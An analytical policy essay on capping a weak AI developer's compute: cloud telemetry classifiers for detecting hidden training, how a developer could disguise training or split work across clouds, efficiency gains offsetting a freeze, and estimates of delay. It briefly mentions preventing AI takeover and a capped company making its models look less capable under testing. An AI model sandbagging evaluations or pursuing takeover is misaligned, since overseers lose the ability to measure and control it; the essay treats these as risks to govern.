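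A cloud provider's billing records set an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. To work out how much it actually did, the provider has to distinguish training from other uses. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of closely linked chips busy at a steady rate with little outside traffic, while serving a model to users involves constant traffic in and out.

The best recent test of whether cloud providers could detect training is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. They trained a classifier on about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as graphics. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of readings were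 nearly always enough.

When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work, the classifier still did well against most disguises, including ones it had not been trained on. But against the hardest disguises, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%, and a frozen developer would have a strong reason to look for disguises like these. Disguises usually waste some computing, which limits their value, but a developer that lost a fifth of its speed on hidden training would still be better off than if it had obeyed the cap. Rahman and Tajdari also tested at most eight chips at a time, while frontier developers train on many thousands.

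When most jobs are not training runs, even a low error rate produces many false flags. The classifier missed about 1% of ordinary training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs. If a cloud runs 1,000 large jobs and 50 of them are training, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 and wrongly flag about 29. Heim and colleagues therefore worry about reporting innocent customers to the government. The problem is smaller for a cap on one developer, because the provider would only have to ask that developer about its flagged jobs.

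*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers other signals for distinguishing training from inference. Number format is unreliable, because some developers use low precision for training as well as inference. Monitoring whether a model's parameters change in memory is more promising, since only training changes them, but according to the report, this method would take up to three years to develop.

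Even a perfect training detector would miss inference that counts toward the cap. Capabilities compute includes generating synthetic data and the attempts used in reinforcement learning, and both run on the chip as inference. In the earlier example, where a model makes eight attempts at each problem and trains on the best one, training accounts for only 27% of the operations. The provider might notice that the text from the other 73% never leaves the data center, while answers to customers do. But ten trillion tokens take up only around 40 terabytes, so a developer could cheaply send them to its own computer to make the work look like serving customers.

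Somebody has to see a computing job's code or data to determine what the job was for. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas on the chips will eventually let a customer prove a fact about a job, such as how much compute it used, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. Until someone does, the cloud provider can check how much compute a developer used, but an auditor with access to the developer's logs has to check what the compute was used for.

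### One cloud, or several

Suppose a weak developer rents 100,000 chips from a single provider, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. It uses 100 million for capabilities work and the other 116 million to serve customers. The regulator freezes the capabilities figure at 100 million. If it froze the total instead, the developer could move the chip-hours it uses to serve customers into capabilities work.

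A better method is to split the account in two. The developer gets 100 million chip-hours a quarter on a research account and unlimited chip-hours on a customer account, where it may not train models. The provider can meter the first account exactly and needs the classifier only for the second. The developer could still disguise some capabilities work on the customer account as inference, but training a large new model would be hard to conceal, so cloud enforcement suits that case best.

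The provider needs a reason to cooperate. It loses a sale whenever it refuses the developer chip time, unless another customer wants the chips. Some providers also own part of the developer, as Amazon and Google do of Anthropic, and Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The Bank of Boston's history suggests that providers would take their duties more seriously once one of them had paid a large fine.

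If the developer rents from three providers and each knows only that the limit is 100 million chip-hours, the developer can use 100 million at each. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, but competitors that share information about their customers may break antitrust law. A cap on a named developer avoids that problem, because the regulator can collect the figures itself and give each provider part of the limit, such as 50, 30 and 20 million. The developer could ask to move some of its allowance between providers.

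A single large training run is hard to spread over several clouds because the chips must constantly exchange data over fast connections. Experiments and data generation are much easier to divide, and they make up most of a developer's research computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends assuming that any number of a cloud's customers may be working together for one actor. Checking who owns each customer would catch a subsidiary or a shell company, but not an independent firm that sells the developer training data, which is one more reason to count purchased data against the cap.

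The developer could also rent chips abroad. The November rule suggests that regulators could reach foreign clouds by making their supply of American chips depend on whom they serve. But the rule counts a customer's chips only within one data center or a group of linked ones, so a customer that used two unconnected companies could stay under the threshold at each. Commerce has also aimed the rule only at customers from embargoed countries, and might need new authority from Congress to use it against an American developer.

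### Developers that own their chips

Know-your-customer rules fail when the developer owns its data centers. Google trains its models on its own chips and also rents chips to other companies, while Meta has built large data centers for its own use. When a company uses its own computers, no other company bills it or can refuse it service. Heim and colleagues sensibly say that such a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal, but it would then have to report on itself and enforce its own cap.

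A developer that is also a cloud provider has a further advantage, because it can expand its research computing by taking back chips it rents out. If it owns a million chips, uses 300,000 for its own research and rents out the other 700,000, taking back a tenth of the rented chips would increase its research computing by 23%. It wouldn't have to buy any chips, so a regulator watching its purchases would miss the increase.

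Egan and Heim think that covering in-house computing would probably require additional legal authority. Several kinds of evidence would then have to replace the provider's records:

- **Chip sales.** Heim and colleagues mention a registry in which companies report every sale and transfer of an advanced chip. Since so few companies make these chips, it would give a fairly complete count of what each developer owns, but wouldn't show what the chips were doing.
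- **Inspections.** Inspectors could visit without warning, compare the chips in the building with the registry and check the developer's logs against the machines. They could also use a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, but the owner of a chip controls its software and could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would need tamper-proof hardware to prevent this.
- **Power use.** A large data center can't hide its electricity consumption from the company that supplies it. The organization that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, NERC, plans to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. Its purpose is to keep the grid stable, but a regulator could use the register as a list of places to look.

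Comparing the chip register, the power meter and the developer's logs can show when one of them is false. A developer with 200,000 registered H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, should use about 280 megawatts when they are all busy. If the meter reads 350 megawatts, the site may contain another 50,000 unregistered chips. If it reads 280, the chips can supply at most 432 million chip-hours a quarter, and the developer's logs have to account for all of them as capabilities work, other work or idle time. The check is less precise with a mixture of chips, since newer ones do more work for the same power, and a site that generates its own electricity would need a separate meter.

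Together these checks could find a hidden cluster, but not mislabelled capabilities work on known chips. A cap therefore depends much more on the auditor when the developer owns its chips than when it rents them. If auditing isn't good enough, the regulator could use a cruder limit and stop the developer from taking delivery of new chips. This is easy to enforce because the manufacturers would do it, but the developer could still move its existing chips from serving customers to research.

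Heim and colleagues also suggest whistleblower schemes, licenses for data center operators and limits on the closest partnerships between developers and providers. These would all take longer to set up than customer checks at a few large clouds, so a government that wanted to act quickly would probably start with the clouds. But a cap that worked only on rented chips would favor companies rich enough to own theirs, and it would give developers that feared being capped another reason to build their own data centers.

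## Whether more efficient algorithms would undo the cap

Even if checks using auditors, cloud providers and power meters stop a weak developer's compute from growing, its models can still get better as its algorithms become more efficient. How far this undoes the cap depends on how fast efficiency improves and whether a shortage of compute slows that improvement.

### The arithmetic of a freeze

If rivals' training compute grows fivefold each year and everyone's algorithms become three times as efficient over the same period, the rivals' effective compute (training compute times the gain in efficiency) grows 15-fold a year, while that of a developer whose compute is frozen grows threefold.

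That sounds as if the freeze removes four fifths of the developer's progress, but it removes less. Going from 1 unit of effective compute to 10 tends to improve a model about as much as going from 10 to 100, so the fair comparison is between logarithms. If the rivals' compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency grows by a factor a, a frozen developer progresses at

ln a / (ln a + ln c)

of its rivals' rate. With a = 3 and c = 5, that is 41%, and the developer needs about two and a half years to make the progress that its rivals make in one. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the developer keeps 59% of its rivals' rate and needs only 1.7 years.

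Faster efficiency gains don't help the developer catch up. Whether efficiency triples or grows tenfold in a year, its rivals end the year with five times its effective compute, provided that everyone's algorithms are equally good. A freeze meant to give a company a reason to fix its faults therefore works about as well at either rate. But a freeze meant to stop an insecure company from building anything more worth stealing fails at both, because the company's effective compute still grows. To hold it level, the regulator would have to cut the developer's compute each year to a third of the previous year's level if efficiency tripled, or to a tenth if it grew tenfold.

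### Measured gains in training efficiency

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which used results from hundreds of language models to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. But models with newer algorithms usually had more compute too, so it's hard to tell which of the two made them better. The paper cites an argument by Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, that correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold. Over 11 years, that would lower the average annual gain only from 2.5-fold to twofold.

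Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their individual effects. Even after including improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

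Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind nearly all language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. The other large change was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between bigger models and more training text. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers attribute 88% of the gain they can account for, measured in logarithms, to these two changes. The extrapolation is long, because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model.

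If this is right, part of the apparent gain from better algorithms came from having more compute, and a frozen developer wouldn't get that part. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The second model would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the 2025 methods, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. But when it tries the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP, the result matches only what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain.

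In this example, a frozen developer would get the 2.5-fold gain and keep 40% of its rivals' rate of progress, compared with the 52% that the reported gain implies. Davidson has heard rumors of tenfold efficiency gains a year and guesses that companies calculate them the first way. But he expects the correction to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

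Better training data has contributed more than better model designs, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better models a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from carefully filtered text. They also think the newer designs mattered mainly because they made much bigger training runs possible, which a comparison at a fixed small scale can't show.

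In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a person would take. They isolated the effect of compute by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models, because models within each family share training methods and differ only in compute. From that effect and the growth in task length since 2019, they estimated an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate rests on only two families, and the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off for the largest models.

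The estimates imply quite different things for a freeze while rivals' compute grows fivefold a year:

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Share of rivals' rate that a frozen developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | 2012–2023 | 1.5 at most | 20% |
| Patel and Han, at small scale | 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 28% |
| Epoch AI, with Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | 2.0 | 30% |
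| Epoch AI, as published | 2012–2023 | 2.5 | 36% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Rumors that Davidson mentions | Recent | 10 | 59% |

A frontier developer probably gains more from newer methods than the small-scale experiments suggest, because even with its compute frozen, it would still be training at a scale where those methods work well.

Epoch AI's figures for falling prices don't belong in this table because they measure the cost of using a model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, partly because chips get cheaper and small models improve. A developer can also lower this cost by using more training compute, since a small model trained for longer can match a bigger one and is cheaper to run. The 61% that the formula would give for a 13-fold fall is therefore meaningless.

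### The acceleration in 2026

All the measured estimates in the table end by 2025, and progress may have sped up since. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives the pretraining loss of successive OpenAI models. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower value means the model predicts text better after pretraining.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

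Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses compute better, so efficiency isn't necessarily improving seven times as fast. A frozen developer would gain only from using compute better. The figure also depends on how one draws the trend. METR's range is about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Techkoll adds that two broad indexes of what models can do show no matching break, and that the decline in Anthropic's loss sped up less clearly than the decline in OpenAI's.

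OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was also unusually slow, which makes its later progress look faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they came out almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and within months applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute. Greg Brockman had described the model OpenAI finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

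If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the slope before or after the break. At METR's rates, loss fell by roughly 0.09 in the four years before the break and by 0.12 in the nine months after it. That averages about 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate. The measurements may also be flawed, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

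Even a moderate speed-up would matter for a cap. If efficiency now improves ninefold each year instead of threefold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, a developer whose compute is frozen still progresses at 58% of its rivals' rate. A regulator designing a cap for 2027 shouldn't rely on the threefold figure, which comes from the years before 2024.

### Whether a cap slows the search for better algorithms

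The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a frozen developer's efficiency improves as fast as everyone else's. But researchers need compute to test new ideas, so if they have less of it, they might find fewer improvements.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. A developer frozen at 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter could repeat them about 2.5 million times in one quarter.

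Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they rearrange the same arithmetic and a short test is enough to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading one model's training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and also about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A freeze at a frontier company's current level would be far looser than either cap.

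Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the search for better algorithms takes. They leave out failed experiments, and they usually leave out later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model, which can take far more compute than the original experiments. They also cover only pretraining innovations from open models. If felipecalerof is right that final training runs use just a tenth of a developer's research compute, developers spend heavily on the rest, presumably because they think they need it.

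On the other hand, researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on unpromising ones. They could still do a lot of efficiency research at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, but each failure used little compute. It is unclear how many of these gains would carry over to a model thousands of times larger.

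Barnett found that the compute needed for an innovation is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) among innovations that needed a significant amount. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. If an experiment takes 1% of a frozen developer's compute at the start, a comparable one would take 2.5% after one year, 6% after two and 16% after three. A freeze would therefore barely limit the search for innovations at first, but would limit it more the longer the freeze lasted.

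Whitfill and colleagues have a model in which compute matters much more. Suppose A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. They assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find and λ measures how much extra compute helps. While E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, researchers still find improvements, but more and more slowly.

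In the starting case of fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, with β set to 1 for illustration, the developer's efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year of a freeze instead of threefold, and 3.2-fold over two years instead of ninefold. The developer then progresses at 27% of its rivals' rate in the first year and averages 21% over two years, compared with 41% in the original calculation.

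The model leaves out research labor, which Whitfill and colleagues call a contestable assumption. Tadepalli's formula gives labor slightly more weight than compute, and labor now includes AI systems that write code and run experiments. If that labor keeps growing, the slowdown will be milder than the model suggests. The model also describes a slowdown that affects all the compute used to find an idea. When only one developer is under a cap, everyone else keeps looking for better algorithms, and many of their ideas will eventually reach the capped developer through papers and new employees. I think this second weakness matters more for a cap on a weak developer, because the cap can't restrict other people's research.

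### Chinese developers under export controls

The closest thing to a real test is in China, where developers have had restricted access to advanced American chips since 2022. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained its model with 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta used 30.8 million hours, on better chips, for a model that performed about as well or slightly worse. On the face of it, a developer short of chips had at least matched Meta's model with an eleventh of the chip time.

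Part of that difference comes from a design choice that was already well known. Llama uses all of its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time. The two models came out five months apart, and general progress of threefold a year would explain a factor of only 1.6. DeepSeek's figure also covers only the model's final training, so it doesn't include the compute used in the experiments that led to those methods.

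DeepSeek's compute wasn't frozen either. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls and could sell in China until the rules tightened in late 2023. The fund behind DeepSeek had also bought thousands of advanced chips before the controls began. Other Chinese companies could rent chips in third countries, which American rules largely allowed until November 2026. Export controls are therefore a weaker restraint than a compute cap would be, and DeepSeek's progress doesn't show that a developer could keep up under a real freeze. Its chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on chip shipments, not money, which suggests that even this weaker restraint was holding it back.

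Chinese developers could also read American research and train on the outputs of American models. A capped American developer could do the same, so this access makes the comparison more useful, though it would weaken most natural experiments. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five itself, and even that number may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. A capped developer could probably get many of its improvements from elsewhere too. Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in China, because developers there already have enough hardware for the experiments.

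Magic, an American company with far fewer chips than the leading developers, has become much more efficient without any legal limit on its compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Magic's run used roughly half the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020. The advantage was 45-fold on research papers, 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute as its first, and it predicted text better than every open pretrained model Magic tested. These comparisons cover only pretraining, and only rivals that publish their models, so the best closed developers may already have equally good methods. If they don't, a developer whose compute was frozen could improve a great deal by learning Magic's methods, without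 any more chips.

### Using more compute after training

A developer that can't train a bigger model can let its existing model work longer on each question, as OpenAI's o1 does. The model might try several approaches, check them and keep the best. This extra computation is inference, so a cap on training runs wouldn't count it.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference can usually train with about 100 times less compute and get equally good results. It also estimates that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

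Suppose the first exchange rate also holds for smaller amounts. After a one-year freeze, a developer's rivals have five times its training compute. The developer could make up the difference by using 5 to 11 times as much inference per answer. After two years, the rivals have 25 times as much training compute, and the developer would need 25 to 125 times as much inference per answer.

Few companies could afford to serve millions of customers that way, but a developer could easily afford it for a few hundred important research problems. So could someone who had stolen a copy of the model and had a specific target. A freeze on training might therefore make the developer's products less competitive well before it limited the most dangerous uses of its models.

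Inference can substitute for training only up to a point. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, argues that a given model's performance eventually levels off, so each further improvement takes more and more inference. It also points out that longer tasks take more computing, just as they take people more time. A rise in inference spending therefore isn't always a substitute for training.

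The developer can also save compute by building on an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using an existing model to train a new one can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and that enlarging a trained model can save 20% to 76%. Reuse would weaken a ceiling on the largest training run if the ceiling counted only new operations. A developer limited to 40 units a run could train a model with 40 units one year and add 40 the next, producing a model trained with 80. The ceiling should count the original training, as SB 53's threshold does.

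### Tightening the cap, widening it or adding a measure of capability

A regulator that expects efficiency to triple each year could cut the developer's compute by about 24% every quarter, which would leave a third of it after a year. But errors in the forecast would compound. After three years, the developer would have a 27th of its original compute. Its effective compute would be unchanged if efficiency had tripled each year, about 70% lower if efficiency had only doubled each year, and about 37 times higher if efficiency had grown tenfold each year.

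Tightening is also very hard on a single company. If the weak developer's compute falls to a third each year while its rivals' grows fivefold, rivals that started level with it will have 15 times as much after one year and 225 times as much after two. Few companies would remain serious competitors after that. A tightening cap makes more sense when it applies to the whole field, so that no developer gains on another, or when a developer's security is so bad that its models shouldn't improve at all.

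The regulator could reduce the guesswork by measuring efficiency at the capped developer itself. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well their newest methods do at the previous year's scale, and a regulator could require that comparison in the quarterly report. The developer would need to include its best methods, but it would have a reason to hold them back. It would probably also use small test runs to save compute, and those could miss gains that appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate depends on which older method is the baseline. Progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another, so the regulator would have to choose the baseline before the cap began.

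Capping all capabilities compute is a better first step than tightening a cap on training runs, because the developer can't get around it by moving compute from training runs to experiments or data generation. If the model by Whitfill and colleagues is even partly right, the broader cap also slows the search for efficiency, and this effect grows over time. The cap wouldn't stop the developer from using ideas from outside the company or making improvements that need little compute. Choosing better training text may be one such improvement, and Patel and Han found that better data was the larger source of gains.

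Measuring capability could show whether developers were making large gains despite the cap. In Mowshowitz's article, a METR employee calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could use this loss as an early warning before the developer finishes the later stages of training.

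Pretraining loss wouldn't be enough on its own. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. The regulator would also need a broad set of capability tests for the finished model, run by someone other than the developer, since a capped company would have a reason to make its models look less capable than they were.

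For a weak developer, I would use the capability measure to decide when to tighten the cap. The regulator would first freeze capabilities compute and record how fast the developer's models had been improving. If their scores kept rising at half that rate, efficiency would be offsetting much of the freeze, and the regulator could order a cut. If the scores barely moved, it could leave the compute limit alone, even if efficiency was growing tenfold a year elsewhere.

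## How much delay a cap would buy, and what follows when it ends

The delay from a cap depends on how well a developer's researchers can work with fewer chips. Those researchers now include AI systems, whose number can grow far faster than a human staff, so the delay depends a lot on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

### Compute and labor in research

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input to production replaces another. Let K be the compute a developer has for research and L the research labor of its people and AI systems, with both equal to 1 today. The speed of algorithmic progress is then

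R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The higher ρ is, the more easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes R = √(K × L), which is close to the one Tadepalli uses. When ρ is below zero, each input limits how much the other can contribute.

Suppose AI multiplies a developer's research labor by ten while its compute stays fixed. If substitution is easy, with ρ = 0.5, research speeds up to (½ + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3 times its old rate. If substitution is hard, with ρ = −1, it speeds up to only 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 1.8 times, because most of the new researchers are waiting for experiments to run. The same formula gives the effect of taking compute away:

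| ρ | Ten times the labor, same compute | Unlimited labor, same compute | Same labor, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | No limit | 0.43 |
| 0 | 3.2 | No limit | 0.32 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.18 |

When ρ is negative, a shortage of compute also slows research more when labor is more plentiful. At ρ = −0.2, a developer that loses nine tenths of its compute keeps 28% of its research speed with today's labor, but only 15% with a thousand times as much labor.

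Recent experience at AI companies seems to fit a value near zero. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for the company's research as a whole to go twice as fast. Tadepalli's formula, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55, gives almost exactly the same answer. Both are judgments, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The formula treats labor and compute as separate inputs, but AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a cap on all capabilities compute cuts both. If AI systems did all the research, cutting capabilities compute to a tenth would cut K and L to a tenth, and research would go at a tenth of its old speed whatever the value of ρ. As AI takes over more of the research, the delay therefore depends less on how well labor replaces experiments and more on whether the cap covers the AI systems doing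 the research.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that fixed compute might not slow AI research until late in such an explosion. Economists' estimates of ρ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, run from about −1.2 to −0.15 for other industries. Epoch AI had used a figure for American manufacturing, −0.4, to argue that a surge of AI labor would soon be limited by the number of experiments it could run. At −0.4, even unlimited labor could make research only about six times as fast.

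Davidson doesn't think the manufacturing figures carry over, for several reasons:

- They come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
- Over long periods, industries reorganize to make use of whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might do this in weeks.

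He concludes that ρ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range the exact value makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, an increase that would far outweigh the effect of a freeze on chips.

A skeptic can reply that small experiments aren't enough, because researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest training runs. If a company keeps making its models bigger, better algorithms don't let it run more of these tests. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so these large tests have become scarcer, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

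Data from AI companies haven't settled the argument. The most direct attempt covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should have shifted strongly toward compute, and they did. The estimated elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is about 2.6, so ρ is about 0.6.

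The same data give the opposite answer if the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. These experiments became much more expensive as training runs grew, and companies didn't replace them with staff. The estimated elasticity is then −0.1. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, which would mean no substitution. The data are also thin, and the figures for research compute come from multiplying each company's training compute by one fixed ratio taken from OpenAI.

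Even the near-frontier version doesn't clearly favor a cap. In that version, progress depends on the ratio of research compute to the largest run, so a capped developer that shrank both in proportion could run as many near-frontier experiments as before. It would find improvements as quickly, but for smaller models.

Davidson's position is compatible with a cap slowing research considerably. He asks how far additional labor can speed up research when compute is fixed. If he is right about ρ, a developer that kept the same labor but lost nine tenths of its research compute would still lose about 70% of its research speed. His argument is stronger against a freeze than against a cut, because if compute were frozen while AI labor grew tenfold, research would go about three times as fast.

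### The estimates of delay

Whitfill and colleagues make the most pessimistic forecast for a developer short of chips. In their model, the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. That length had been doubling about every seven months. A cap that let compute double each year instead of quadrupling would halve the growth rate, so task length would double every 14 months. A 20-fold increase, roughly from a working day to a working month, would then take five years instead of two and a half.

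In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. When the model uses those forecasts, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years late. The 80% milestone is delayed more because most of the progress toward it happens in the slow years.

Because the model leaves out research labor, it rules out a surge driven by AI researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labor to the model. If that labor keeps growing while compute growth slows, progress slows less than in the main model.

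In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, a much deeper restriction that leaves a company only a tenth of its research compute makes progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The estimate assumes the cut falls equally on experiments, AI researchers and final training runs.

It doesn't become ten times slower because the company keeps what it already has. On the day of the cut, its models do start to improve at a tenth of the old rate, since it has a tenth of the computing to train them with. But its researchers go on finding better algorithms, which make each remaining operation worth more, so progress recovers until the models are improving as fast as the algorithms. If c is the factor by which compute falls, k the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the lasting slowdown is

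N = (k × c^β)^(1/(1+β)).

With c = 10, β = 1 and research effort proportional to the square root of compute, k is about 3.2 and N is √(3.2 × 10) ≈ 5.6. N would be 3.2 if ideas didn't get harder to find at all, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely fast.

The baseline for this estimate is a company whose compute and labor are already frozen. Progress that would take such a company six months would take about three years after the cut. The slowdown would be larger compared with a company whose compute was still growing.

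Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. Starting from the 66% in their example, this is a 4.4-fold cut, and by the formula above, progress would be about three times slower at first. But the cap limits only the share, so compute for capabilities work still grows with the company's total. If that total doubles every six months, capabilities work returns to its old level of compute after about 13 months. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, though it is a rough check and not their method. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

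Gan gives a cleaner example of the same effect. In a scenario where AI would go from automating coding to outdoing top experts in 18 months, halving the share of compute used for capability research delays the second milestone by 4.1 months if compute doubles every six months, or 7.5 months if compute doesn't grow.

At the other extreme, Lifland's median estimate of the delay from Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

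| Restriction | Who is restricted | Estimated effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows from about 2028 | OpenAI, as an illustration | One-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive 4 years later | Growth at the 2018–2025 rate |
| A tenth of the research compute | One company | Progress about 6 times slower | Compute and labor frozen |
| Capabilities work limited to 15% of compute | Every leading developer | 1 year | No cap |
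| One training run postponed by six weeks | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days | No postponement |

The estimates differ mostly because the restrictions differ in what they cover and how long they last. Postponing one run doesn't restrict a developer's other research, while the tenfold cut covers everything indefinitely. Assumptions about labor explain some of the rest, since Whitfill and colleagues leave out the AI researchers who drive progress in the AI Futures Project's model.

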